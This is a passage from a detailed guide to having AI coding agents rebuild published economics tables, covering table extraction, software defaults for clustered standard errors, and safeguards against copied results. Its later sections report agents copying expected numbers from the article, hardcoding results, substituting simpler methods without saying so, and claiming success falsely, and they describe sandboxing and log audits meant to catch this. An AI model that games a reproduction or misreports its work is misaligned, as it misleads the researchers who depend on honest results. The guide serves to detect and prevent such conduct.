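All these fields make the summary long and rigid, so Kohler and colleagues tested whether a simpler one would be enough. For ten papers, they replaced the structured summary with a free-form document that reads like a well-written methods section. It describes the differences between columns in a phrase ("columns 2 and 4 add controls") instead of giving each regression a separate entry. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 then rebuilt the tables again, with everything else unchanged.

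The prose version lowered letter grades by about a third of a step on average, which is within the spread across repeated runs with the same summary. The coefficients were about as close to the originals as before. Ten papers are too few to distinguish a small real loss from chance.

The test mostly changed how the information was arranged, so it doesn't show that detail is unimportant. The prose instructions still required the model to follow cross-references, list every control the paper names and describe each sample. The agents also had the same table templates as before, which supplied the exact row and column labels that the prose left out. Someone reproducing a single paper can probably write the summary as ordinary prose if it contains the same facts.

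### From a printed table to an empty one

A single extraction produces two copies of each published table. The agent fills in a copy with the numbers removed, and its results are later compared with the complete copy. Because both copies come from the same extraction, their rows and columns match.

Kohler and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini images of the PDF's pages, because this worked better than using the text stored in the file. The model creates a record for every cell. For the breakfast coefficient in column (2) and its standard error, the records would contain the following:

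| Part of the record | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Row 1, column 2 | Row 2, column 2 |
| Labels | Free breakfast; (2) | Free breakfast; (2) |
| Text as printed | 1.50** | (0.75) |
| Value | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Type of statistic | Coefficient | Standard error |
| Stars | 2 | None |
| Belongs to | – | Row 1, column 2 |

The last entry links the standard error to its coefficient. The comparison step needs this link to measure how far a rebuilt coefficient is from the original in units of the original standard error. If the record pointed to the wrong coefficient, a small difference could look large, or a large one small.

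The type of statistic matters because a number in parentheses isn't always a standard error. In one paper in the sample, the rows below the estimates contained p-values from a randomisation test. OpenCode with GLM-5 filled them with standard errors, so those cells could not match even where the estimates were right. Table notes usually explain what the parentheses contain, which is one reason to copy the notes into the summary.

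To blind the table, a program makes a copy and deletes the values and stars. In readable form, the breakfast template would look like this:

| Outcome: test score (0–100) | (1) | (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Free breakfast | XXX | XXX |
| | (XXX) | (XXX) |
| Household income (thousands) | | XXX |
| | | (XXX) |
| District fixed effects | No | Yes |
| Observations | XXX | XXX |

Each XXX stands for a number that the agent has to compute. The cells for household income in column (1) are empty, as they are in the original, so the agent can infer that the first regression doesn't include income. Because the template repeats some of the summary, a disagreement between the two can reveal a mistake. If the summary listed income as a control in both columns, for example, the empty cells would show that this was wrong.

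The researchers checked the extraction by hand on 24 tables from five randomly chosen papers. Every table in portrait format was extracted perfectly. Tables printed sideways or running over several pages had occasional errors in the second or third decimal place. These errors matter because many coefficients are small. If the model misreads 0.012 as 0.015, an agent that correctly computes 0.012 appears to be 20% off.

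Extraction problems removed about 8% of the tables, spread over 18 papers, from the comparison. Six further papers had usable data but no extractable tables. The study also left out tables in separate online appendices. If the lost tables are mainly long or oddly formatted, the remaining ones are somewhat easier to read than those in the literature as a whole, though perhaps not easier to reproduce.

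### Figures

Figures go through a similar process. The model describes the axes, legend and layout of each plot and writes a short Python script that draws the plot in its original style without the data. The agent computes the data and runs the script. Kohler and colleagues skip flow charts, photographs, maps and other images they class as conceptual.

Results are harder to hide in a figure than in a table, because the script sets the axes to roughly the published range. An axis from 0 to 4, for example, suggests that the effect is positive and smaller than 4. Figures are also harder to score, because a vision model has to judge whether two plots look alike, and nobody knows how reliable those judgements are. The researchers therefore report no success rate for figures. In their example, from a study of daytime racial diversity and white public opinion, the rebuilt plots show the same main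 trends as the originals but differ in some visual details.

### Choosing the data files

A reproduction package can contain dozens of files, and the agent should get only the data. In Kohler and colleagues' system, GPT-5-mini uses the README and file list to pick the smallest set of files that would allow a full reproduction. If the package has several versions of the same data, the model should choose the least processed one. It also has to classify the data as complete, partly missing or entirely missing. Of 59 papers that the Institute for Replication had reproduced perfectly, 54 had at least some usable data.

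The model has to infer a lot from file names. A folder may contain `survey.dta`, `survey_clean.dta` and `survey_final2.dta`, and only the authors' code shows for certain which script created each one. The model isn't allowed to read the code at this point, so it relies mainly on the README. The selection should also leave out saved tables and log files, since these often contain the published results.

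Many READMEs don't help much with this extraction. In the Institute for Replication's project with the journal *Psychological Science*, Brodeur and colleagues asked the reproduction teams to rate the README in each package.

| README | Share of packages | Fully reproducible from the final data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 23.9% | 87.5% |
| Unclear | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| None | 32.8% | 50.0% |

Packages with an unclear README did no better than packages without one. Packages with a clear README had a success rate of 87.5%, but there were only 16 of them, and authors who write a good README probably keep their code and data in better order too. The table therefore doesn't show that a better README alone would raise the success rate that much.

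Some teams in the project also found packages that seemed to have changed since publication. Anyone preparing files for an agent should record the package's version and download date, because a later discrepancy could come from a file that the authors have since replaced.

### Starting from raw or prepared data

The choice between prepared and raw data determines how much of the research the agent has to repeat. With prepared data for the breakfast study, it would open one file with 4,800 rows and would be very unlikely to get the number of observations in column (1) wrong. With raw data, it might have to merge test results with income records and decide what to do about pupils who changed schools during the year. It would get 4,800 observations only if it made the same decisions as the authors.

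The *Psychological Science* project shows how much difference this makes to human teams.

| Result | From the final dataset | From the raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reproducible | 58.2% | 28.4% |
| Partially reproducible | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Not reproducible | 9.0% | 37.3% |

Missing files explain part of the gap. Final datasets were fully available for 74.6% of the articles, but raw data and cleaning scripts were each fully available for only 46.3%. If every full success came from an article with complete data, the success rate among those articles would be about 78% from the final dataset and 61% from the raw data. Missing files would then explain much of the gap, but starting from raw data would still be harder.

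An agent that rebuilds the analysis faces a harder task than these teams did, because it doesn't get the cleaning scripts even when they exist. It has to work from the paper's description, and authors tend to describe cleaning briefly. Brodeur and colleagues found that fewer than half of the preregistrations they examined included data-cleaning procedures, even though researchers use preregistrations to set out their plans in advance.

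Prepared data have a drawback too, since the authors' cleaning mistakes carry over. Among the articles in which the teams found a problem, 23.8% had one in data filtering or sample construction.

If a package contains both raw and prepared data, it makes sense to run the rebuild once from each, in separate folders so that the agent can't use the prepared data when it is meant to start from the raw data. If the results match the paper only when the agent starts from the prepared data, the mismatch probably comes from the cleaning.

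Gao and Xiao studied 324 finance and accounting papers and found the original authors' data or code for only 20, so for most papers their agents rebuilt the dataset from commercial and public databases. Those databases have changed since the original authors used them. Among papers that reported an effect in a particular direction, the agents reproduced the main estimate for 15 of the 18 with the original authors' materials (83%) and for 39% of those without. Authors who share their files may also write clearer papers, so the files may not account for the whole difference.

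### How extraction errors surface, and how to catch them

Kohler and colleagues consider their methods summaries high quality overall. An error in a summary can be hard to recognise later, because the agent followed the summary exactly. If the extraction skips a row of a table, the row is missing from both the template and the answer key, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

| Extraction error | What happens later | Spot check |
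|---|---|---|
| The summary omits a sample rule | Observation counts are too high | Apply the rules to the data and compare the counts with the paper |
| The summary contains "standard controls" or "see Appendix B" | Agents choose different variables and get different coefficients | Search for such phrases |
| The summary reveals a result | A match is less convincing than it looks | Search for estimates, stars and words such as "increases" |
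| The answer key has a misread digit | Several agents agree on a number that differs from the key | Check the cell against the PDF |
| The template lacks a row or column | No discrepancy appears | Count the rows and columns in the PDF |
| A data file is missing or wrong | Cells stay empty, or the agent uses a substitute variable | Look for every variable in the chosen files |

The first of these checks probably deserves the most time. Gao and Xiao gave it to a separate agent, which listed every sample rule and observation count in a paper and compared them with the rebuilt data. It found fixable gaps in 246 of the 324 papers, and 115 still had such gaps after at most two rounds of review. In 87% of the failed reproductions where both counts were available, the sample size was off by more than 1%.

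A wrong row count doesn't always mean a wrong estimate. Counts also differed in some successful reproductions, and across all papers the size of the gap was only modestly related to the error in the estimate (rank correlation 0.28). But counting rows takes seconds and doesn't require knowing the result, so it is a good test to run before any regression.

Dividing a coefficient by its standard error and comparing the ratio with the reported significance stars helps catch misread digits. The breakfast coefficient of 1.50 has a standard error of 0.75, so the ratio is 2.0, which fits the two stars. If the model had misread the standard error as 0.95, the ratio would be 1.58, too low for any stars. The check would miss a misreading of 0.76, so someone still needs to check sideways and multi-page tables by eye.

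The same arithmetic can expose mistakes in the paper itself. Alizadeh and colleagues found an estimate in Brady and Finnigan's article marked with two stars, although its test statistic of 2.458 warrants only one under the table's legend. Even the runs with full access to the original materials failed to match that cell. A person who finds such a conflict should first check the PDF. If the extraction is correct, they should leave the answer key as printed and add a note.

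When Kohler and colleagues look for the source of an error, they take something the paper specifies, such as clustering by school, and ask whether a careful reader of the methods summary alone would know to do it. This test works just as well before the agent starts. Checking the sample, controls and standard errors of one main table this way takes a few minutes, and correcting the summary at that point prevents the same mistake in every later run.

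## Writing and running the new code

Once the agent has the methods summary, the templates and the data, it writes programs that carry out the described analysis. Some choices in the code are research decisions, such as which rows to keep, and others are software defaults. Two statistics packages can give different standard errors for the same regression on the same data, so a rebuilt table can differ from the published one even if the agent understood the method perfectly.

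### The workspace and the working order

In the system that Kohler and colleagues built, the agent's working folder for the breakfast study would look like this at the start:

| File or folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| `TASK.md` | The research question, a description of the data, the processing steps, the tables to produce with their file names, and the rules |
| `methodology_summary.json` | The full methods summary |
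| `table_templates/` | One blinded template per table |
| `data/` | A link to the data files, which are stored elsewhere |
| Instruction file | Settings for the particular scaffold |

The task file also prescribes an order of work:

1. Open the data files and check the column names and basic structure.
2. Write `prepare_data.py`, which loads and cleans the data for all the tables.
3. Write the script for one table, run it, fix any errors immediately and check the output before starting the next table.
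4. Confirm that every script has run and that every output file exists.

The instructions call for only a quick look at the data because the summary already describes the variables, but a longer look would be worth the few extra minutes. If the agent prints each variable's minimum, maximum, most common values and number of missing entries, it can notice that an income of 999,996 is a code, or that a price is in cents. It should also check whether each row represents a pupil or a pupil in a particular year, since that affects every merge.

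Kohler and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.4 mostly ran short pieces of Python straight from the command line, while GLM-5 saved its scripts first. Code run from the command line appears in the log but not in the folder, so if the agent created a file that way, the saved scripts might fail on another computer. Rerunning all the scripts in a fresh folder with only the data would be a stricter last step and would reveal this problem.

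### Choices to make before the run

With one script per table, a reader can trace a number to one short file, and a crash in the Table 5 script doesn't affect Tables 1 to 4. The scripts need to share their data preparation, or two tables that should use the same sample may end up with different ones. But one wrong filter in the shared `prepare_data.py` then changes every table. Some agents also write a shared file of functions that run the regressions and format the tables, and a wrong setting for standard errors there would affect every table that uses it. A single long program makes sense mainly when the tables build on each other, for example when Table 4 uses predictions from the model in Table 3.

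Because the agents write Python, their programs are more independent of the original code and won't repeat a bug in a Stata add-on. But Python has different defaults, so someone has to separate software differences from real mistakes. Writing in the original language avoids most of that work. Kohler and colleagues let the agent work in Python but call R through the `rpy2` bridge when a method exists only as an R package.

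If the README names the software and commands the authors used, it helps to tell the agent, whichever language it uses. Many articles omit these details, so providing them makes more sense when the goal is to find errors in the results than when it is to test whether the article is complete.

The agent also needs a rule for gaps in the summary. The task file permits "reasonable assumptions based on common practice in the field", which the agent should note in comments in its code. As long as these assumptions are easy to find, this is more informative than the stricter rule of leaving the affected cells blank. Blank cells would show exactly where the paper is incomplete, but one missing sample rule could empty a whole table, and nobody would learn whether the detail mattered.

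A single assumptions file would be better than comments spread over ten scripts, which are hard to find. An entry might read: "The summary doesn't cover the 212 pupils who took the test twice. I kept their first score but could have kept the higher one. This choice affects both columns." The agent can then also run the alternative. If the coefficient barely changes, nobody needs to spend time on that gap in the summary. The agent should name its main version before anyone compares the results with the paper, because otherwise the evaluator could pick the version that matches best.

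Limits on time and money are harder to set. The best-performing combination in the study also used the most computation, but the researchers didn't vary the budget experimentally, so the extra spending may not explain its lead. A very tight limit is more clearly risky, because an agent that can't finish the specified analysis may run a smaller one. A limit per table prevents one difficult table from using up the whole budget. For slow methods, the agent can test its script on a few repetitions before running them all. Leftover money is probably better spent on a second independent run than on a longer first one, because differences between the two point to details the agent had to guess.

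### A worked example with clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors cause much of the trouble between packages. Their formula uses the regression's residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes. Residuals tend to be too small, because a regression fits its own sample a little too well. Packages therefore multiply the variance by a correction slightly above 1, but they don't all use the same one. The manual entry for Stata's *robust* command gives this formula for linear regression:

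**Correction = G/(G − 1) × (N − 1)/(N − K)**

G is the number of clusters, N is the number of observations, and K is the number of coefficients, including the constant. With 20 clusters, 1,000 observations and five coefficients, the correction is 20/19 × 999/995, or 1.057. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the correction raises it by a factor of 1.028. A program that omits the correction reports a standard error about 2.7% too small. If the paper prints a coefficient of 0.400 with a standard error of 0.200, the rebuilt table will show 0.400 and 0.195.

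Most of this gap comes from the number of clusters. With N and K unchanged, it looks like this:

| Clusters | Correction | Standard error too small by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.255 | 10.7% |
| 20 | 1.057 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 1.025 | 1.2% |
| 200 | 1.009 | 0.5% |

The breakfast study has 120 schools, so the omission would not change the printed standard error of 0.75. In a study of five regions, its effect would be easy to see.

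An agent can leave out the correction without noticing. The clustered estimator in linearmodels, a Python library for panel data, adjusts for the number of clusters only if the user sets `group_debias=True`. In the example with 20 clusters, leaving it off by itself makes the standard error 2.5% too small. According to the library's *Formulas and Mathematical Detail*, the K in the formula depends on a separate setting, `debiased`. With both settings on, the result equals Stata's.

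Even if the standard errors match, the significance stars may differ. For clustered data, Stata takes the p-value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, where G is the number of clusters. This distribution has wider tails than the normal distribution when there are few clusters. statsmodels, a Python statistics library, uses the normal distribution by default with robust standard errors. With 20 clusters, a coefficient of 0.400 and a standard error of 0.200 give a p-value of 0.060 in Stata and 0.046 in statsmodels, so the reproduced coefficient gains a second star even though it and its standard error match the paper.

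### Counting the fixed effects

Fixed effects make the differences larger, because packages disagree about whether to include them in K. The documentation for fixest, an R package for regressions with fixed effects, shows this with data on investment by 10 firms over 20 years. The regression has firm and year effects and clusters by firm. Without clustering, the packages agree on the standard error to the last digit. With clustering, they don't:

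| Software | Effects included in K | G/(G − 1) applied | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, `lm` with `sandwich` | Firm and year | Yes | 0.0649 |
| Stata `xtreg`; fixest | Year only | Yes | 0.0633 |
| R, `plm` | None | No | 0.0569 |

The largest is 14% above the smallest. Stata's `xtreg` doesn't count the firm effects because each firm lies entirely within one cluster. The Python package pyfixest's *On Small Sample Corrections* explains this rule, and the package has a setting for each way of counting.

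Knowing that a paper's results came from Stata isn't always enough to reproduce them. In a post to a mailing list for Stata users, Jiang (2014) ran the same regression on simulated data with `regress`, `areg` and `xtreg`. The coefficients were identical, but the clustered standard errors differed, again because of how the fixed effects are counted. This matters a great deal in short panels. Suppose a study observes 500 people twice each and clusters by person. With `regress`, K includes an effect for every person, so (N − 1)/(N − K) is 999/499, or about 2. With `xtreg`, it is about 1. The standard error from `regress` is 41% larger, which can be enough to remove one or two significance stars. In either case the article would probably mention only individual fixed effects and clustering by individual, which doesn't identify the command.

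Such a difference is easy to recognise once the published numbers are available, because the correction multiplies every standard error in a regression by the same factor. If the coefficients match and all the standard errors in a column are, say, 2.7% too small, the correction is the likely cause. Clustering by the wrong variable usually changes each standard error by a different proportion.

Pyfixest is a sensible choice for a paper that used `xtreg` or `reghdfe`, a Stata add-on for regressions with many fixed effects. It follows the rules of fixest, whose clustered standard errors match those from both commands. If the paper used `regress` with a separate variable for each group, the agent should set `k_fixef="full"`. The agent should also record the version of each package, since fixest's p-values have matched Stata's only since version 0.7.0.

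### Other defaults that change the numbers

Some commands drop observations by default. A singleton is a fixed-effect group with only one member, such as a district with one pupil. The district effect fits that pupil perfectly, so the pupil doesn't affect the other coefficients. `reghdfe` removes singletons by default, according to its help file, cited in a reply in the Statalist forum thread *which observations are not dropped with xtreg but dropped with reghdfe*. It does so repeatedly, because removing one can create another. If three districts in the breakfast study had one pupil each, `reghdfe` would report 4,647 observations instead of 4,650. The coefficient would be the same, but the standard error might change slightly.

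Stata's `logit` command, which models yes-or-no outcomes, can also drop observations when a variable predicts the outcome perfectly. If every pupil in a district passed a test, for example, the district effect predicts a pass for all of them. An agent whose `logit` table has slightly more observations than the published one should look for such groups before it changes the sample rules.

Missing values can do more damage because Stata, Python and R compare them differently. Stata treats a missing number as larger than any other number, so the condition `income > 50` is true for a pupil with no income record. In pandas, the usual Python library for handling data, the same condition is false, and in R the result is missing. If the authors used this condition to identify high-income families, Stata would count the 150 pupils without a record as high-income, and Python would count them as low-income.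 Both would report 4,800 observations, so the row count wouldn't reveal the problem. If the authors overlooked Stata's rule, the rebuild has exposed a real mistake in their code.

The cluster variable can have missing values too. Stata's manual has an example with 74 cars, five of which have no value for the cluster variable. The `regress` command drops those five before estimating and gives a coefficient of 1.90 on gear ratio. A program that fits the regression to all 74 cars and drops the five only when it computes the standard errors gives 1.46. An agent that treats clustering as a final step could easily drop them too late in the same way.

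Weights have several meanings. A frequency weight of 3 means that a row counts as three identical observations, whereas Stata rescales analytic weights to add up to the number of rows. The two types give the same coefficients but usually different observation counts and standard errors. A phrase such as "weighted by population" doesn't show which type the authors used, so the agent should compare the expected sample size with both the number of rows and the sum of the weights.

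Stata's default method for calculating percentiles differs from the one in pandas and R, which matters when authors cap extreme values or divide a sample into quarters. For ten incomes of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, Stata puts the 25th percentile at 30, while pandas and R interpolate between neighbouring values and give 32.5. With thousands of different incomes the gap is usually tiny, but with a small sample or a coarse scale it can move people from one group to another.

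A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers within one program, but the same seed gives different draws in Stata, R and Python because they generate random numbers differently. Bootstrapped standard errors, which come from re-estimating a model on many random resamples of the data, can therefore match only approximately. With 1,000 resamples, such a standard error typically varies by about 2% from one seed to another, so a published 0.75 might come back as 0.73 or 0.77. More resamples would make the agent's number more stable, but they can't remove the randomness in the published one.

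A few statistics have the same name but different definitions in different packages. According to *Implementation Choices* in the linearmodels documentation, the package calculates R-squared, the share of variation that a model explains, differently from Stata, which bases it on a correlation. A reproduced R-squared can therefore differ from the published one even when everything else in the column matches.

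### Common failures and how to notice them

Agents also make plain mistakes. Some of the signs below are visible as soon as the script has run, while others appear only when you compare its output with the published table.

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file among similar ones | The agent loads `survey_clean.dta` instead of `survey_final2.dta` | Observation counts are off in every table that uses the file |
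| Wrong units | The data are in cents and the paper uses dollars | Coefficient and standard error are off by the same factor, often 100 or 1,000; their ratio is unchanged |
| Faulty merge | Some pupils appear twice in the income file | The data have more rows after the merge than before |
| Simpler estimator | A difference in averages replaces a more complex model | The script never calls the method named in the summary |
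| Swapped columns | Results for two experimental groups trade places | Each column matches the other's published numbers |
| Shortcut after an error | The script uses 50 resamples instead of 1,000, or skips a file that won't load | Reduced settings, or code that suppresses errors |
| Partly empty table | Coefficients are present but standard errors are missing | Placeholders remain in the template |
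| Wrong label | The agent renames a row in the output | The number is in the file, but the comparison treats the cell as missing |

Kohler and colleagues looked informally at reproduced coefficients that were very far from the published ones. Some of the discrepancies came from using the wrong file, but most came from wrong units. Unit errors can make results look very different, but they are among the easiest problems to fix and don't cast doubt on the paper.

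When an agent substitutes a simpler estimator, the change is harder to notice because the table looks complete. One example is the paper for which OpenCode with GLM-5 reported standard errors instead of randomisation-test p-values. The paper estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, using a specialised R routine with control variables. All seven combinations of model and scaffold replaced this routine with something simpler, and none of their tables showed any obvious sign of the change. Claude Code took the difference between two simpler effects, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex multiplied coefficients from ordinary regressions, and mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 filled the table from a difference in averages. Codex with GPT-5.4 also swapped the columns for two experimental groups. When every agent misses the same method, the description of that method is probably part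 of the problem.

A script that runs without errors is weak evidence of a successful reproduction. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning experiments. They counted 93% of the runs as executing robustly, but only 13 of the 30 as free of shortcuts and other failures. Sixteen left part of the experiment undone, six changed the setup without reporting it, and five replaced a core part of the method. In one case, the component that should have generated answers didn't compile, so the agent substituted a program that looked up exact matches, and the scores still came out right. Unfinished runs are probably less common with economics tables, because most regressions need less memory and time than training neural networks. Large simulations and long bootstraps, however, strain memory and time in a similar way.

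Yu and colleagues also tested which of their system's checks helped. The system compares the final numbers with the paper's, checks whether the code contains the required components, and assesses whether the procedure fits the paper's purpose. With all three checks, the average score was 44.2 out of 100. It fell by 0.7 points without the comparison of numbers, 1.6 without the check on components, and 5.5 without the assessment of the procedure. For a regression table, a similar check would list the estimator, sample, controls and clustering from the summary and find the line of code that implements each one. A second agent could do this without seeing any published results.

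Empty table cells are the easiest failure to catch. Across the combinations that Kohler and colleagues tested, agents produced a usable number for 81% of coefficients on average but for only 72% of standard errors. The task file has the agent verify that each output file exists, and a half-empty table passes that test. A short program could instead give the agent a list of the remaining placeholders, and the agent would then have to fill each cell or explain why it is blank.

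## Preventing and detecting copied or remembered results

A cell with the right number can hide a failure that an empty cell would reveal, because the agent may have copied the number instead of computing it. Agents often did this in early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system.

Suppose an agent reports 1.50 for the breakfast coefficient in column (2), as the paper does. If the agent could not have known that number, the match is good evidence that it ran the same analysis as the paper, because few wrong analyses would give exactly 1.50. If the agent could read the paper, it might report 1.50 whether its analysis was right or wrong, so the match is very weak evidence.

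An agent that knows the target can also keep trying analyses until one matches. If the target is 1.50 and each wrong analysis has an independent one-in-50 chance of producing it, the chance of at least one match in ten tries is 18%, and the final script will look like an honest reproduction.

A model may also have read the paper or its code during training, and hiding files does nothing about that.

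### What agents do when they can read the article

SocSci-Repro-Bench, the benchmark of reruns described earlier, normally gives agents the package without the article. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with each article's PDF added, then again with the PDF and a prompt that steered the agents towards the published results.

| Tasks correct, average of three runs | Package only | Package and article | Package, article and steering prompt |
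|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all 221 tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code, 10 impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, all 221 tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex, 10 impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Access to the article raised both agents' overall scores slightly. It probably helped Codex work out which scripts to run and in what order, since the share of tasks with no usable output fell from 17.8% to 12.2%. But on the ten tasks that are impossible because data or code are missing, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3% (11 wrong answers out of 30 over three runs). Alizadeh and colleagues explain that the agents tended to take the expected number from the article instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it.

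One of these tasks comes from a study of cheating on survey questions. The study has a German and an American sample, but the package contains only the German data. An agent can therefore compute the share of German respondents who cheated, 0.236, but not the American share. The task tells the agent to answer "No Data" when the data are missing, so an agent that gives a number for the Americans has ignored an explicit instruction.

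The overall score hides this problem because the impossible tasks make up less than 5% of tasks. On the other 211 tasks, Claude Code's accuracy rose from about 93% to 96%, and some of that gain may come from copying too. When a result is reproducible, a copied number matches a computed one, so only the impossible tasks can reveal copying. Copying is also hard to detect in rebuilds. The Kohler sample includes papers with partial data, and an agent with access to the article could fill in cells that should stay empty.

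The steering prompt presented the work as a check of alternative analyses and favoured results close to the article's. Alizadeh and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy on the impossible tasks from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex, but these comparisons use different baselines. The steered agents also had the article, so both should be compared with the middle column of the table. On that comparison, the prompt hurt only Codex, which fell from 27 right answers out of 30 to 18, while Claude Code went from 19 to 21. The prompt also made Codex more persistent. It now produced an output for almost every task, which explains much of the rise in its overall score.

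Ten tasks are too few to measure these effects precisely, but the effects are a good reason to word the agent's instructions neutrally. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that a journal could easily ask an agent to verify that the results reproduce. That request sounds harmless but reveals the answer the journal hopes for. It is safer to ask what the analysis produces and to accept "this can't be computed" as a complete answer.

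### Instructions and technical isolation

The easiest safeguard is to tell agents not to look for the results. In their task file, Kohler and colleagues instruct agents not to open files outside the working folder, apart from the data, and not to search for the paper, its authors, its results or earlier attempts to reproduce it. They also switched off web access as far as each scaffold's settings allowed. But the paper and the original package stayed on the same machine, so an agent that ignored the rule could have opened them.

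An agent can find the authors' code without intending to cheat. Its data folder is a link to files stored elsewhere on the machine. If a data file seems to be missing, the agent may naturally follow the link and look in the neighbouring folders, one of which may contain the code.

Technical isolation can prevent an agent from looking up the published results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, runs each agent's commands in a container, a closed environment that includes only the folders someone has chosen to put there. RECLAIM's agents are allowed to read the paper, but the same method would keep a paper and its package out of reach in a rebuild.

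| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to look | Lookups by an agent that follows the rule | An agent that ignores or misunderstands the rule |
| Blocked tools and commands | Ordinary web searches and downloads | Other commands with the same effect |
| Container with selected folders | Access to any other file on the machine | Results left inside the selected folders |
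| No network connection | All web access | Files already in the container |

None of these removes what the model learned in training.

Blocking individual commands is weak protection on its own. The settings Alizadeh and colleagues published for Claude Code block web searches and the usual download commands, but a short Python script can open a web address without using any of them. The researchers therefore also ran both agents in a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach. But they let the agents install missing software, which normally requires a connection. For a rebuild, it would be better to install the common statistics packages beforehand and keep a local copy of the others, so the network can stay off for the whole run.

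Results can also be hidden in the files the agent is supposed to have. Three research assistants went through the 54 packages in SocSci-Repro-Bench and removed saved results, preregistrations and anything that identified the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues then gave Claude Code the articles and had it search the same folders. It found author names in folder paths, links to personal repositories and other identifying details in file names, all of which the assistants had missed. For a rebuild, a simple extra check is to search the data folder for a few of the paper's more unusual numbers, such as a coefficient with four decimals, before the agent starts.

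### Checking the logs and scripts afterwards

Because their isolation was incomplete, Kohler and colleagues checked every run afterwards for signs that the agent had looked where it shouldn't.

The first check is an ordinary program that extracts every full file path and web address from the log. It sorts the paths into allowed ones, such as the working folder and the linked data, and forbidden ones, such as the original package, the paper's PDF and anything else outside the working folder. It also flags download commands. The program gives the same result every time it runs on the same log, but it only catches patterns it was written to match. It can miss relative paths such as `../paper.pdf`, where `..` means "one folder up", and paths that a script assembles from pieces.

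GPT-5.4-mini then reads the log and the files the agent produced. It looks for results the agent fetched from outside and for access to the paper or the original code. For each suspected breach, it has to cite the lines and rate the severity and its confidence. The log contains every command but only shortened outputs, so a published number far down a long printout might not appear. The model raised too many alarms, so the researchers inspected the severe cases by hand and repeated a run if they confirmed a breach. They don't report how many runs they repeated, which would have shown how often the agents broke the rules.

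A separate audit looks for hardcoding, where a script contains a result as a fixed number. In the breakfast study, a hardcoded script might contain the line `coef = 1.50` instead of running the regression and writing its coefficient to the table. GPT-5.4-mini reads all the agent's scripts and looks for numbers that end up in the table as results without being calculated from the data. It must distinguish these from legitimate constants, such as the 9999 that marks a missing income.

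The audit classified 293 runs as clean and flagged the other 42, about one in eight. Kohler and colleagues grade each run from 0 to 5, where 5 is the best. The clean runs averaged 3.03 and the flagged runs 2.55. If the agents had been hardcoding the published numbers on a large scale, the flagged runs should have scored higher than the clean ones. The flagged runs also don't inflate the study's overall results, since leaving them out would raise the average grade from 2.97 to 3.03.

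The comparison doesn't rule out that hardcoding helped in some runs. If five of the 42 runs had copied everything and earned a 5, the other 37 would only need to average about 2.2 for the overall average to be 2.55. Difficult papers may also cause both hardcoding and low grades, since an agent that can't get a method to work is more likely to type in a number and to do poorly. And an agent that has never seen the results may have made up a number that has no calculation behind it, which would be a serious failure of a different kind from copying and would usually earn a bad grade.

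Two simple additions would separate these cases better. An ordinary program could search the scripts for the published values, because a typed-in number that matches the published one to the last digit is much more suspicious than one that doesn't. Someone could also rerun the finished scripts on a copy of the data with a tenth of the rows removed at random. Nearly every computed coefficient would change a little, while a hardcoded one would stay the same. The rerun would also expose a script that reads its results from a saved file, which the audit could miss because the script contains no suspicious number.

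Neither the audit nor these additions would catch an agent that tried many analyses and kept the one that matched the published result, because its final script would still compute everything from the data. Only the log shows the discarded attempts, so it should be kept in full, and a reviewer should check it for regressions that the agent ran repeatedly with small changes and no stated reason.

### Tracing each number to the run that produced it

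Salunkhe and colleagues take almost the opposite approach to Kohler and colleagues. They give their agents the paper and the value to reproduce, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. A correct number in the final report therefore earns no credit unless the agent shows that the number came from an experiment it ran.

A second language model, Claude Sonnet 5, acts as the auditor. It treats the agent's report as unproven claims, looks for the command that produced each number, and checks whether that command used the right data and settings. If the logs don't contain enough evidence, the auditor can write its own script to recompute the result from the agent's saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. It then gives a score from 0 to 10, and a run needs at least 8 to count as a reproduction. If the auditor finds a serious violation, such as a number copied from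 the paper or typed into the code, the scoring program replaces the auditor's score with zero.

The benchmark has 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and four agents attempted each paper once. Of the 400 attempts, 73 counted as reproductions, and serious violations disqualified 53. Only a minority of the 53 were simple copying, and the rule also covers offences such as using the wrong dataset or reporting an invented score. In a separate classification of what went wrong, nine attempts were cases where the agent ran the right experiment, missed the target, and then reported a better number from a file in the authors' repository. A check for hardcoded numbers could miss this because the number may never appear in the agent's code.

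The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They claimed success in 128 attempts, while the auditor accepted 73. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 successes, and the auditor accepted ten of its attempts.

The auditor makes mistakes too. Three people graded the 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor had an F1 score of 0.82 against their verdicts on which runs were reproductions. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the auditor's accepted runs that the people also accepted with the share of the people's accepted runs that the auditor also accepted. The agreement on overall verdicts is fairly good, but the score doesn't show how many copied numbers the auditor missed.

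The agents could edit the folder that holds the command log, and the system had no check for changes. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge this and tell the auditor not to trust the files. A better solution is to write the log somewhere the agents can't reach, which takes almost no extra work.

For rebuilding economics tables, tracing works best as an addition to hiding the results. It can show that a regression produced the 1.50, but not why the agent chose that regression. RECLAIM's agents know the target, so they could adjust an analysis until it fits, and the auditor would have to spot this in the log. An agent that never sees the target can't adjust its analysis this way. Tracing is also easier for regressions than for machine learning, because most regressions run in seconds and a reviewer can run the script again.

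### What the models may remember

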